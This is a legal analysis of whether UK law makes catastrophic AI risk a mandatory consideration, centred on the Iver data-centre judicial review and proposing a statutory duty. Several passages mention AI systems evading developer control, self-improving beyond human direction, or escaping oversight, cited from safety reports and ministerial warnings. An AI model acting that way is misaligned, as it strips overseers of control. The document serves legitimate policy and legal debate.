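The environmental rules for planning decisions impose a more detailed duty than any of these, and campaigners used them against a data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire. The site is a former landfill in the Green Belt, beside the M25 motorway. Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed* reports that the council refused the developer Greystoke's first scheme in September 2022. A minister dismissed Greystoke's appeal in October 2023. Greystoke then proposed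 a smaller scheme of two buildings and 90 megawatts, which the council also refused.

This time the new Labour government took over the appeal. An inspector held an inquiry in December 2024 and recommended approval, and on 9 July 2025 the planning minister, Matthew Pennycook, granted outline permission on behalf of the Secretary of State, Angela Rayner. In his decision letter, published with the inspector's report as the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (2025), he gave significant weight to the need for data centres around Slough and moderate weight to the scheme's contribution to mitigating climate change.

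The Environmental Impact Assessment Regulations 2017 bar an authority from permitting a project likely to have significant effects on the environment without a full assessment of those effects. For many large projects, the authority must first decide whether such effects are likely, a step called screening. The regulations list what it must consider, including the project's use of natural resources, its pollution and the risks to human health. The Secretary of State had screened the Iver scheme and decided it needed no full assessment. The inspector saw no reason to disagree, because the servers would be air-cooled and use little water, and the grid operator had not objected to the scheme's demand for electricity.

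Foxglove, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan had told the inquiry that Greystoke's green promises were not binding. Greystoke's energy strategy relied partly on the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry pledge to match electricity use with renewable or carbon-free energy. Greystoke would not run the data centre and could not make a future operator join the pact. A condition of the permission required at least 10 per cent of the site's "regulated" energy to come from local renewable or low-carbon sources. In building regulation, that term covers uses such as heating and lighting but not the servers, which use most of a data centre's power.

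### A "serious logical error"

The two groups launched their claim in August 2025. The government at first defended the decision, but conceded in a letter of 19 January 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* (2026), the Secretary of State accepted that the screening had relied on measures to limit environmental harm, that the permission had not secured all of them, and that this was a "serious logical error". The permission should therefore be quashed.

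The department's defence was that it could secure the missing measures at the reserved matters stage, when a developer with outline permission returns for approval of details such as layout and landscaping. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *C G Fry & Son Limited v Secretary of State* (2025), which concerned a housing development in Somerset, ruled out that defence five weeks after the department filed it. The court held that an authority cannot use the later approvals to take back what the outline permission has already allowed, so any promised measures missing from the permission could not be added at that stage.

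The government conceded only this point. It did not accept that the screening should have covered the emissions from running the computers, which is probably the more important question for a campaigner against data centres. Greystoke conceded neither point and contested the hearing on 22 January, but Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) reports that the judge allowed the claim to go ahead on every ground.

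In April 2026 Greystoke conceded that a contract with the council would have to make its environmental measures binding. Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) does not mention an order quashing the permission, although the government had said in January that the court should quash it. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) adds that local people still faced a data centre they did not want. The scheme therefore seems to have survived, with firmer environmental commitments.

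A concession by one developer doesn't bind other developers or judges, so this is not a legal precedent, although both groups called it one. But other developers' lawyers have noticed it. The law firm Gowling WLG advises that promised measures should count at the screening stage only if they are clearly defined and enforceable. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) reported in December that Foxglove was preparing a similar claim against Central Bedfordshire Council, which had approved a data centre at Houghton Regis without a full assessment.

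### Why the claim worked, and an embassy that shows the difference

Because the regulations already required the Secretary of State to screen for environmental effects, Foxglove did not need to persuade a judge that no reasonable minister could have ignored the data centre's electricity use. The groups could instead examine the reasons for the screening result and show that they were incoherent.

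In *Royal Mint Court Residents’ Association v Secretary of State* (High Court, 2026), a London residents' group had no such rules to rely on. In January 2026 the government granted planning permission for a new Chinese embassy close to telecommunications cables. Two months earlier the Home Secretary had approved secret national security measures, including work to make the cables more resilient, but had not told the planning minister. The residents argued that the planning minister should have considered who would pay for the work and whether it would mean digging up their roads.

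The general planning duty to have regard to "material considerations" does not specify any particular matter, so the residents accepted that they had to show the omission was irrational. The court held that they had no arguable case on this ground, because national security was the Home Secretary's responsibility and she had not asked for China to pay. So the general duty did not help the residents much.

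### What nobody at Iver mentioned

The inspector summarised pages of objections to the Iver scheme, and none concerned dangers from AI itself. People complained about the Green Belt, lorries, asbestos in the old landfill, diesel generators, flooding and wildlife. One resident feared that the site would attract a security threat to the neighbours. Another objector mentioned AI only to point out that large training facilities did not need to be near London. The claimants' public statements were about power, water and carbon.

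An objector worried about great crested newts could point to a rule, and the permission requires the developer to carry out a new newt survey before building starts, but no rule covered concerns about what the servers would run.

The nearest thing is an item in the screening list, which includes the risk of "major accidents and/or disasters relevant to the development concerned". A bold claimant could argue that an AI catastrophe is a disaster and that a data centre is relevant to it. *Finch* (2024) gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court held by three to two that Surrey County Council should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil that a proposed well would produce, as well as those from the well site. But the majority relied on the fact that somebody would inevitably burn the oil, and contrasted it with steel, which has many uses. Computing power is much more like steel,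 because what happens at Iver will depend on which models the operator runs and what its customers do with them, and many of those customers may only be storing their accounts. A claimant who relied on this item would probably lose.

Other large data centres may go through the Planning Act 2008, which lets ministers take a project out of the council's hands. On 4 December 2026 the government published a direction under the Act for a campus in Norfolk (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)). A minister who decides an application under the Act must have regard to certain documents, including the local council's report on the project's impact, and to any other matters that the minister *thinks* are important and relevant. The minister therefore judges whether to consider AI risk. Section 10(3) would not make it mandatory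 either, because that section applies to policy statements, not individual applications, and refers to the climate.

### Laws that bind AI companies

Legislatures that have dealt with severe AI risk have mostly put duties on the companies that build the systems. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious and widespread harm to public health and safety. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must happen in one of several ways, such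 as the model helping somebody make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

A company that breaks SB 53 can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. But the Act does not require Californian officials to consider catastrophic risk when they approve a data centre, so a neighbour could not use it to overturn an approval.

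Both laws give officials some duties. California's Office of Emergency Services must run a system for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission must "take into account" a list of criteria, including a model's size and number of users, when it uses its own judgement to designate a model as posing systemic risk. These criteria are mandatory considerations, and a company could go to the EU's courts if the Commission ignored one. But they concern which companies to regulate, and they do not bind British ministers.

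### What British ministers must consider

As of December 2026, no Act in force in the United Kingdom names catastrophic AI risk as something ministers must consider, and no government bill before Parliament would do so. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill on AI in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025. The bill proposed an AI Authority with a duty to have regard to several principles, one of which was safety, security and robustness. That duty would have applied to the Authority rather than to ministers, and the bill did not single out catastrophic risk.

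The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closer because it requires councils, the emergency services and some other bodies to assess the risk of an emergency from time to time, and it defines an emergency broadly enough to cover an AI disaster that threatened serious damage to human welfare. But the duty concerns preparing for emergencies. Even if a council concluded that AI was a serious risk, the Act would not require its planning committee to consider that risk when a developer applied to build a data centre.

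New Zealand's section 5ZN lets officials consider the climate target "if they think fit". A similar permission for AI would change little, because few ministers are likely to believe that the law forbids them to consider catastrophic risk.

### A one-sentence duty

Parliament could create the missing duty quite briefly:

> When deciding whether to approve, fund or buy a facility or system for training or running advanced artificial intelligence, a Minister of the Crown must have due regard to the desirability of reducing the risk that such intelligence will cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse, accident or its own conduct.

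The opening words exclude officials such as librarians and parking wardens from the duty. They would also exclude councils, which decide most planning applications, so Parliament might want to add them. The word "desirability" comes from section 10(3). It means the clause assumes that there is some risk and that reducing it would be good, though the minister still has to judge how large the risk is. If the clause referred only to "the risk", a minister could briefly consider the matter and conclude that there was none. The word "due" comes from the equality duty, and would let a court require some investigation.

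"Advanced" would need a definition. The EU and California both use the amount of computation used to train a model. That is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so dangerous systems would gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

When Mr Pennycook approved the Iver scheme, his letter did not mention dangers from AI, and nothing suggests that he thought about them. If the clause had been in force and the operator had planned to train advanced models there, failing to consider those dangers would have been an error of law, and the claimant would not have had to prove irrationality. The department could still have argued that the decision would inevitably have been the same, the test that its barrister relied on in the embassy case. That would have been hard to show without a record of what the minister thought about AI.

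A more careful department would include a standard paragraph saying that the minister had considered the risk and did not think it counted against the proposal. A court might accept this if the clause said only "have regard to". If it said "due regard", *Bridges* suggests that the judge would ask what the minister actually knew. The paragraph would probably not be enough if the operator had refused for commercial reasons to say what it would train, and officials had not pressed it or consulted anyone independent.

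The error conceded at Iver could also recur. A minister might approve the building because the operator had promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, but not secure that promise in the permission. A court could quash that decision because the reasons did not support it, even though the minister had considered the risk at length.

But suppose the minister reads the evidence and decides that regulating models would control AI better than refusing permission to build, since the operator could train the same model in Norway. The minister could then lawfully, and quite possibly sensibly, give the risk no weight and grant permission. Even a minister who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and went ahead for the sake of jobs would not breach the clause, because the duty sets no limit on how much risk a minister may accept. The claimant would have to argue instead that the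 decision was irrational, which might well succeed on those facts.

Parliament does set such limits elsewhere. Under the Habitats Regulations, which protect important wildlife sites, an authority may normally approve a project only if it is satisfied that the project will not harm the site's integrity. In *Fry*, the council calculated that one phase of the development would add about 41 kilograms of phosphorus a year to the water feeding a protected wetland, and concluded that it could not rule out harm. The developer won because only government policy gave that wetland the same protection. For a site that the regulations do cover, such doubt is normally enough to stop the project. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a minister would have to refuse any project whose catastrophic risk could not be ruled out, and on present knowledge that might mean refusing every facility built to train advanced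 models.

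## Whether catastrophic AI risk could become a mandatory consideration

Parliament has enacted neither a strict rule of that kind for AI nor the milder one-sentence duty, so a claimant in 2026 would have to rely on the general law. Three British decisions show how far that law goes: consent for a very large data centre where a company will train advanced models, a ministerial strategy for AI growth under no particular Act, and a decision not to introduce AI legislation. For each, the claimant's lawyer has to ask whether a court would review the decision at all, and whether a statute names or implies the risk. If none does, the lawyer must ask whether leaving the risk out, or giving it no weight, was irrational, and then whether a judge would grant a remedy.

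The claimant would use much the same evidence in all three cases, and could download most of it from the government's own website.

### Warnings from the government itself

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The declaration is not legally binding, and under *Hurst* officials can leave even a ratified treaty, such as the one the Heathrow objectors relied on, out of most decisions. But the declaration shows that British ministers have publicly accepted since 2023 that AI might cause a catastrophe.

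The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control permanently, but that they were improving in relevant areas. It also reported wide disagreement about how likely such an escape was. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's team writes independently, so a minister could more easily say that the report's conclusions were not the government's.

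That answer doesn't work for the AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter, in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, say there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The institute has firmer figures on misuse. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

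On 30 November Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control.

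After this, a minister could hardly claim ignorance. In *Peko-Wallsend* and the Newick case, the government already had the information that the minister failed to consider. A planning minister could not easily object that the institute's letter was addressed to somebody else, because Downing Street published it and anyone opposing a development can attach a copy to a representation.

The documents are weaker as commitments. Burnham promised to seek an international agreement but said nothing about refusing data centres, so his statement is probably not government policy on such decisions in the narrow sense the Heathrow justices gave that phrase. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, also cautions that nobody knows how far or how fast AI will take over AI research, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

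Academic support adds little to the case that catastrophic AI risk is a mandatory consideration. Noam Kolt argued in the *Washington University Law Review* that policymakers have a responsibility to consider catastrophic risks from AI and should give more weight to worst-case outcomes. But Kolt was proposing how to regulate, and in *CREEDNZ* Cooke J said that the law does not require a minister to consider something just because a sensible minister ought to.

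### How the government would answer

Government lawyers could point out that some of these papers disclaim any official status. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, states that it "does not represent a policy position" of the government. It also mentions experts who believe that some of the risks are overstated. The disclaimer would matter if a statute required ministers to consider government policy, but much less if a claimant argued that the risk was obviously material, because the claimant would be using the paper as evidence of what officials knew.

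The paper is also out of date. It stated in 2023 that AI agents "struggle to perform most tasks" and often got stuck in loops. By November 2026, as Faisal reports, Anthropic was saying that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development. A minister who relied on the paper's doubts and ignored the 2026 letter would be preferring the older of two government documents for no obvious reason.

Expert disagreement is a better argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. A minister who agreed with them could reasonably spend money on making society more resilient instead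 of restricting computing power. But they urge governments to prepare for AI risks, so a minister could rely on their article to choose a different remedy, but not to ignore the subject.

The government could also argue that any single decision contributes little to the risk of a global catastrophe. The claimant could reply that even a small contribution can mean many expected deaths. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that AI kills everyone, and a particular data centre accounts for one ten-thousandth of that risk. The data centre then adds a one in a million chance of killing about eight billion people, or 8,000 expected deaths. No minister could rationally disregard a factory that was expected to kill 8,000 people, so the claimant would say that the minister must consider the data centre's risk too.

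These figures are invented, and a judge would probably treat them as the "merest assertion" that Peter Jackson LJ discussed in the Cheltenham case. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If the company would otherwise train the same model in a country with no equivalent of the AI Security Institute, approving a British site might make a catastrophe slightly less likely. The same calculation would also make extinction relevant to a delivery of computer chips or a university course in machine learning. A remote causal link does not by itself defeat the claim, because a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. But a claimant who cannot show that the decision increases the risk will struggle to show that no reasonable minister could have ignored that risk.

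Finally, judges are reluctant to interfere with high policy. In a 2004 case about detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial, Lord Bingham wrote that the more purely political a question is, "the more appropriate it will be for political resolution". The House of Lords still ruled against the government, because personal liberty was a matter for the courts. Lord Bingham's point would apply much more strongly in a case about how quickly Britain should adopt AI than in a case about one building.

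### Consent for a training campus

Suppose a developer wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre campus, and tells the minister that an AI company will train its most advanced models there. The site's capacity would equal about half the country's present total, which *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) puts at about two gigawatts. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data centres now nationally significant infrastructure projects* (2026), regulations made in January 2026 allow ministers to direct such projects into the national regime under the Planning Act 2008. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government directed the Norfolk campus into that regime on 2 December.

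A court would certainly review the consent. Judges regularly hear challenges to development consent orders, and a neighbour or an established campaign group would probably have a sufficient interest to bring one.

The Planning Act would not help the claimant much, because it leaves unlisted matters to the minister's judgement. The claimant could reply that ministers themselves have made AI part of the planning argument. Clark and colleagues explain that the government estimates the country will need about six gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and considers this important for gaining the benefits of AI. The claimant could argue that a minister who counts those benefits in favour of building should also count AI's dangers against it.

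No rule of law obliges a minister to consider both sides of a subject. But this is a good rationality argument, because it depends on the minister's own acceptance that what happens on the computers matters to the decision, not on the judge's view of AI. A minister who relied only on local jobs would be much less vulnerable to the argument.

Whether an omission would be irrational depends on the project. It plainly would not be for an ordinary data centre, where companies store payroll records and run websites. The claimant has a much better case if the developer has named the AI company, the company's previous model performed alarmingly in the institute's tests, and an objector sent those results to the minister. That evidence would concern the proposed use of the site, unlike the residents' study at Chiswell Green.

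The minister might not have to consider catastrophic AI risk if another regulator is responsible for it. Since a 1994 case about a waste incinerator in Gateshead, planning decision-makers have been able to leave pollution to the authority responsible for controlling it. In 2014 the Irish heritage charity An Taisce challenged consent for the nuclear power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, arguing that the Irish public should have been consulted about the risk of a severe accident. The Court of Appeal held that the minister could rely on Britain's nuclear safety regime in concluding that such an accident was not likely.

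Nobody licenses the training of AI models in Britain. In his November statement, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, which they can refuse. This gap resembles the one that persuaded New Zealand's Supreme Court in the petroleum case. A planning minister could reply that AI safety is other ministers' responsibility, as national security was in the Chinese embassy case. But in that case the Home Secretary had dealt with the cables, and the reply would be weak if no minister had examined the company's plans.

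The claimant would have an arguable case on these facts but would probably lose. Judges have so far required a very close connection between the omitted matter and the decision, but the harm here depends on what the company builds, how it behaves and whether its safeguards fail.

A claimant may do better with a mistake like the one in Cheltenham. An inspector might, for example, tell objectors that AI safety is "not a planning matter", and the minister might adopt the report. The inspector might be right that the law excludes the subject, since a consideration in ordinary planning cases has to relate to the use of land. But running a dangerous process is a way of using land, and the Planning Act refers more widely to matters the minister thinks important and relevant. It would therefore be legally risky for an official to treat the law as forbidding the minister to consider the risk, and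 safer to write that the minister could consider it and had decided not to.

A minister who considers the risk may usually decide to give it no weight, for instance because a British site would give the institute better access to the company. It would be harder to defend a letter that dismissed the risk solely because the developer had called its models safe, because de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that reliable safety techniques are lacking.

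The government could resist a remedy by using its estimates of need to argue that the outcome would have been the same. *Hippolyte* and Andrews LJ's remarks in the Cheltenham case would help the claimant, especially if nobody had recorded what the minister thought about the risk. The minister would probably have to decide again.

### The policy behind the consent

The better target may be the national policy that will guide these consents. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) is open for consultation until 8 January 2027. According to the UK government's *Planning Act 2008 guidance on the process for carrying out a review*, one function of such a statement is to establish the need for a type of infrastructure. Once ministers designate a final version, anyone who objects to a single campus because of AI risk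 may be told that the need is already settled.

A challenge to the policy statement would also reduce the problem of distance, because the minister would be deciding how the whole country approves large data centres. A minister who encourages several gigawatts of new capacity, partly so that companies can develop AI, has more reason to consider where that development might lead. But the policy would also cover data centres that have nothing to do with advanced models, which would create a different difficulty for the claim.

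The government has so far presented data centres mainly as a matter of growth and local effects. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a voluntary set of tests for developers, has headings on electricity bills, communities, the environment, jobs and Britain's security. The security heading could include dangerous AI, though only indirectly. UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026) describes a cross-party inquiry into whether the draft statement balances investment against the effects on communities, energy and the environment.

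Objectors can submit the institute's letter to both processes now. The department will then have to decide what to do with it, and an unexplained omission would look worse in court. Otherwise, the government will be able to cite *Keep Chiswell Green* against them.

### A growth strategy under no particular Act

Ministers do not need an Act to publish a strategy that promises more AI investment, special zones for data centres and quicker adoption by public services, but the courts can still review it. In 2003 the government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to support new nuclear power stations. Three years later it announced its support after a consultation that Greenpeace considered a sham. In February 2007 Sullivan J agreed that the process had been seriously unfair and declared the decision unlawful, although no statute governed it.

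Greenpeace won because ministers had broken a promise about procedure. A claimant who complains only that a strategy omitted a risk has no such promise to rely on, which can make the claim difficult. In 2020 the broadcaster Chris Packham argued that ministers had mishandled climate change in deciding to go ahead with the HS2 railway, and the Court of Appeal refused him permission. A strategy is also hard to challenge if it changes nobody's legal position and only announces decisions that ministers will take later.

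On the second question, there is almost no basis for finding that a statute implies a duty to consider the risk. Cooke J relied on the intention of the Act, and here there is no Act on AI risk to interpret. The nearest general duty is in the Environment Act 2021, which requires ministers making policy to have due regard to a statement of environmental principles, including the precautionary principle. Campaigners could use that duty against a strategy that ignored the power consumption of data centres. But it fits catastrophic AI risk badly, because the Act is about protecting the natural environment, and the main worry about an AI catastrophe is harm to people.

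The claimant would therefore need to prove irrationality, and in theory the argument is stronger than for a single campus. The strategy would concern AI as a whole, so its subject would be closely connected to the danger. If the Prime Minister says that AI is approaching a dangerous tipping point, and a strategy published the following spring recommends faster development without mentioning control, a judge could reasonably ask how the two are consistent. The Newick ruling was based on a similar failure to deal with an inconsistent decision by the same minister.

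In practice no competent department would publish such a strategy. Burnham has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue AI's opportunities while managing it safely. Any strategy the committee approved would include at least some discussion of safety. The dispute would then be about how much weight to give safety, and weight is where ministers have the most freedom. A court would be very unlikely to find that they had spent too little on safety or allowed companies to move too fast.

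A successful claimant would probably get a declaration that the strategy was unlawful, and ministers would revise it. After losing to Greenpeace, the government consulted again and in January 2008 announced that it still supported new nuclear power stations.

### A decision not to legislate

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe care most about a decision by ministers not to introduce an AI bill, which is the decision a court is least likely to review.

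In 2008 the businessman Stuart Wheeler went to court to make the government hold a referendum on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty. A referendum required an Act of Parliament, and the High Court held that ordering ministers to introduce a bill would intrude on Parliament's role. Ministers introduce bills as members of Parliament, and the courts do not supervise what members do there. The Human Rights Act 1998 has a similar limit. It makes it unlawful for public authorities to act, or fail to act, in a way that is incompatible with human rights, but expressly excludes a failure to put proposed legislation before Parliament.

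The remaining questions are therefore mostly theoretical. A judge who did reach them would find that no statute requires ministers to consider catastrophic AI risk when planning their legislative programme, and nobody could easily show that ministers had overlooked it. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham asked the United Nations in September 2026 for a single set of global principles and standards for advanced AI, hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to restrain the technology. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has since indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill. Waiting for them may be unwise, since it lets other governments delay protection in Britain. It is still a reason for not legislating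 yet, and judges would see its diplomatic side as another ground for not intervening.

Parliament is the place to contest the government's approach to AI risk. A letter published by the UK Parliament asks the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough after a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, or whether it is considering statutory requirements. A minister has to answer publicly, which is more than a claimant could obtain in court.

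The position changes once Parliament has given ministers a power or a duty. In 1988 it created a compensation scheme for victims of crime and let the Home Secretary choose when to bring it into force. The Home Secretary later tried to abandon that scheme and introduce a cheaper one. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case of 1995, the House of Lords held by three to two that he could not, because he had to keep considering whether to bring the statutory scheme into force.

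An AI example may soon exist. The government has said it will amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. This followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham thinks AI tools probably made possible. If the amendment becomes law, a court could check whether ministers carry out the review properly. Leaving out AI-enabled attacks would be a very clear case of irrational omission, though most such attacks fall well short of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

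### Why there is no rule for every AI decision

Courts decide project by project whether a consideration is so obviously material that it must be taken into account, as the Cheltenham court did with phone masts. The cases therefore do not support the rule some campaigners would like to establish, that catastrophic risk is a mandatory consideration in all AI policy.

A hospital that buys software to help radiologists find breast cancer should ask whether the software misses tumours, but nobody would call its managers irrational for not discussing human extinction. The same is true of a council that installs a chatbot to answer questions about bin collections, even if the chatbot runs on a model from a company that worries the AI Security Institute. One more customer makes no real difference to what the company builds next.

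For some decisions the risk may even be a prohibited consideration. An official deciding an AI engineer's visa application has to apply the Immigration Rules. If the engineer satisfies them, the official ordinarily cannot refuse the visa on the ground that the engineer's employer might one day create something dangerous. A rule that made catastrophic risk a mandatory consideration in every decision would give this official conflicting duties.

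A universal rule would also be easy to satisfy and therefore nearly useless. Thousands of officials would paste in a sentence saying they had considered the risk, and that sentence would be least informative in the few cases that need careful thought.

Whether catastrophic AI risk is obviously material to a decision can also change over time. More evidence of danger could make it a mandatory consideration where it is now optional. But if Parliament created a regulator that had to approve every large training run, other officials would have to consider the risk less often. A planning minister, for example, could leave it to the regulator, as ministers do with nuclear accidents. A rule that a court laid down for all AI decisions in 2026 might therefore stop making sense within a few years.

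### Decisions that come close

The argument that catastrophic AI risk is a mandatory consideration is strongest where the public body is helping to create the danger and no other body is examining it. For example, a minister might lend a company one of the state's supercomputers to develop a system that designs its own successors. Officials would know who was using the computer and why, and the Prime Minister has singled out that kind of self-improvement as what could lead to a loss of control. The minister would also have full power to refuse. The company might then go elsewhere, but the minister would at least have to consider that possibility.

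Another example is a contract that puts an advanced model in control of part of the electricity grid. Here the claimant might also be able to rely on a statute, because the Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to have regard to the importance of "maximising public benefit" when they buy things. New Zealand's judges read the words "for the benefit of New Zealand" as covering climate change, and an English claimant could argue that nobody can maximise public benefit while ignoring a real prospect of disaster. English judges might not go so far. But the buyer would still find it hard to argue that ignoring the risk was rational, because a failure would have immediate physical consequences and the buyer would have the model's test results or could ask for them.

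Catastrophic AI risk would most clearly be a mandatory consideration in a decision to stop the AI Security Institute's tests of whether models can escape control, because nobody can sensibly decide to stop looking for a danger without considering it. The minister could still end the tests to save money, or because another country was doing the work better. But a minister who ended them after reading only the budget, with no advice on what the tests were for, would probably have acted unlawfully.

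### The fear that objectors would use the courts to block building

People who worry about catastrophic risks disagree about whether courts should be involved. In an online discussion of using human rights law against such risks, one participant imagined a BBC report from March 2029. With war over Taiwan looming, the chipmaker TSMC plans to build a factory in Britain. A residents' group persuades a judge that planning officials have not sufficiently considered the existential risk of making advanced chips, and the ruling delays the project by at least five years. The participant argued that new rights, and the duties that come with them, had already made infrastructure slow and expensive to build, and that a right not to die from AI would invite relentless abuse.

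The person who had started the discussion did not think courts were that powerful or daring. They thought a judge might act against something whose harm was easy to understand, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous, especially if it had already hurt people, but was unlikely to act against technology in general. The person who replied conceded that abuse was a problem, but thought some delay was worth accepting to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and added that governments often regulate only after courts have recognised a right.

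The critic also cited a study of American Interstate highways by the economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow, which found that construction costs per mile had risen steeply. The reply pointed out that, by the study's estimates, rising incomes accounted for about half of the increase, and incomes and house prices together for almost all of it. That corrects the claim that lawsuits and environmental reviews were largely responsible, but it doesn't remove the worry, because Brooks and Liscow also found their data consistent with a growing "citizen voice" from the late 1960s, when people gained new ways to influence or delay projects.

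The imaginary judgment gets English law wrong by relying on the judge's own opinion of whether officials considered the risk "sufficiently". The residents would have to show that leaving the risk out was irrational. That would be harder for a chip factory than for a training campus, because the factory's chips might end up in cars or hospital scanners.

A human rights claim could be more disruptive, because a judge decides whether the result breaches a right. The European Convention on Human Rights already protects the right to life, so a claimant would not need a new right to cover deaths from AI. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women, finding that Switzerland had failed to protect people adequately from climate change. But the court relied on a large body of agreed science and on states' own commitments, and it was concerned with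 Switzerland's overall framework of laws and targets. A claimant who wanted to stop one factory over a disputed risk would be asking a court to go much further.

But the critic is right about delay. The Heathrow objectors lost, but the courts took two and a half years to settle whether the policy was lawful, and for ten months the policy had no effect. An AI developer whose computers become outdated in a few years might abandon a site well before the final appeal.

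Objectors who only want to stop a building also have easier arguments. *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre* (Parke, 2026) reports that the campaigners' barrister said the government's concession concerned the climate effects of the data centre's electricity supply. Parliament has written detailed rules about such effects, and a claimant who can use them has little reason to spend money on a speculative argument about extinction. Adding catastrophic risk to the law would therefore probably cause fewer extra lawsuits than the critic feared.

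The Developer's *Government scraps public consultation on data centres and major infrastructure projects* reports that the Planning and Infrastructure Act limits legal challenges to nationally significant projects, and that developers no longer have to consult the public before they apply. These changes meet part of the critic's complaint, but ending mandatory consultation also removes an early opportunity to raise an awkward risk while the developer can still change the plans. A minister who wants to avoid litigation over a training campus can ask the AI Security Institute for advice and explain in the decision letter how they assessed it. That would take officials a few weeks and leave a claimant with little to argue about except weight.
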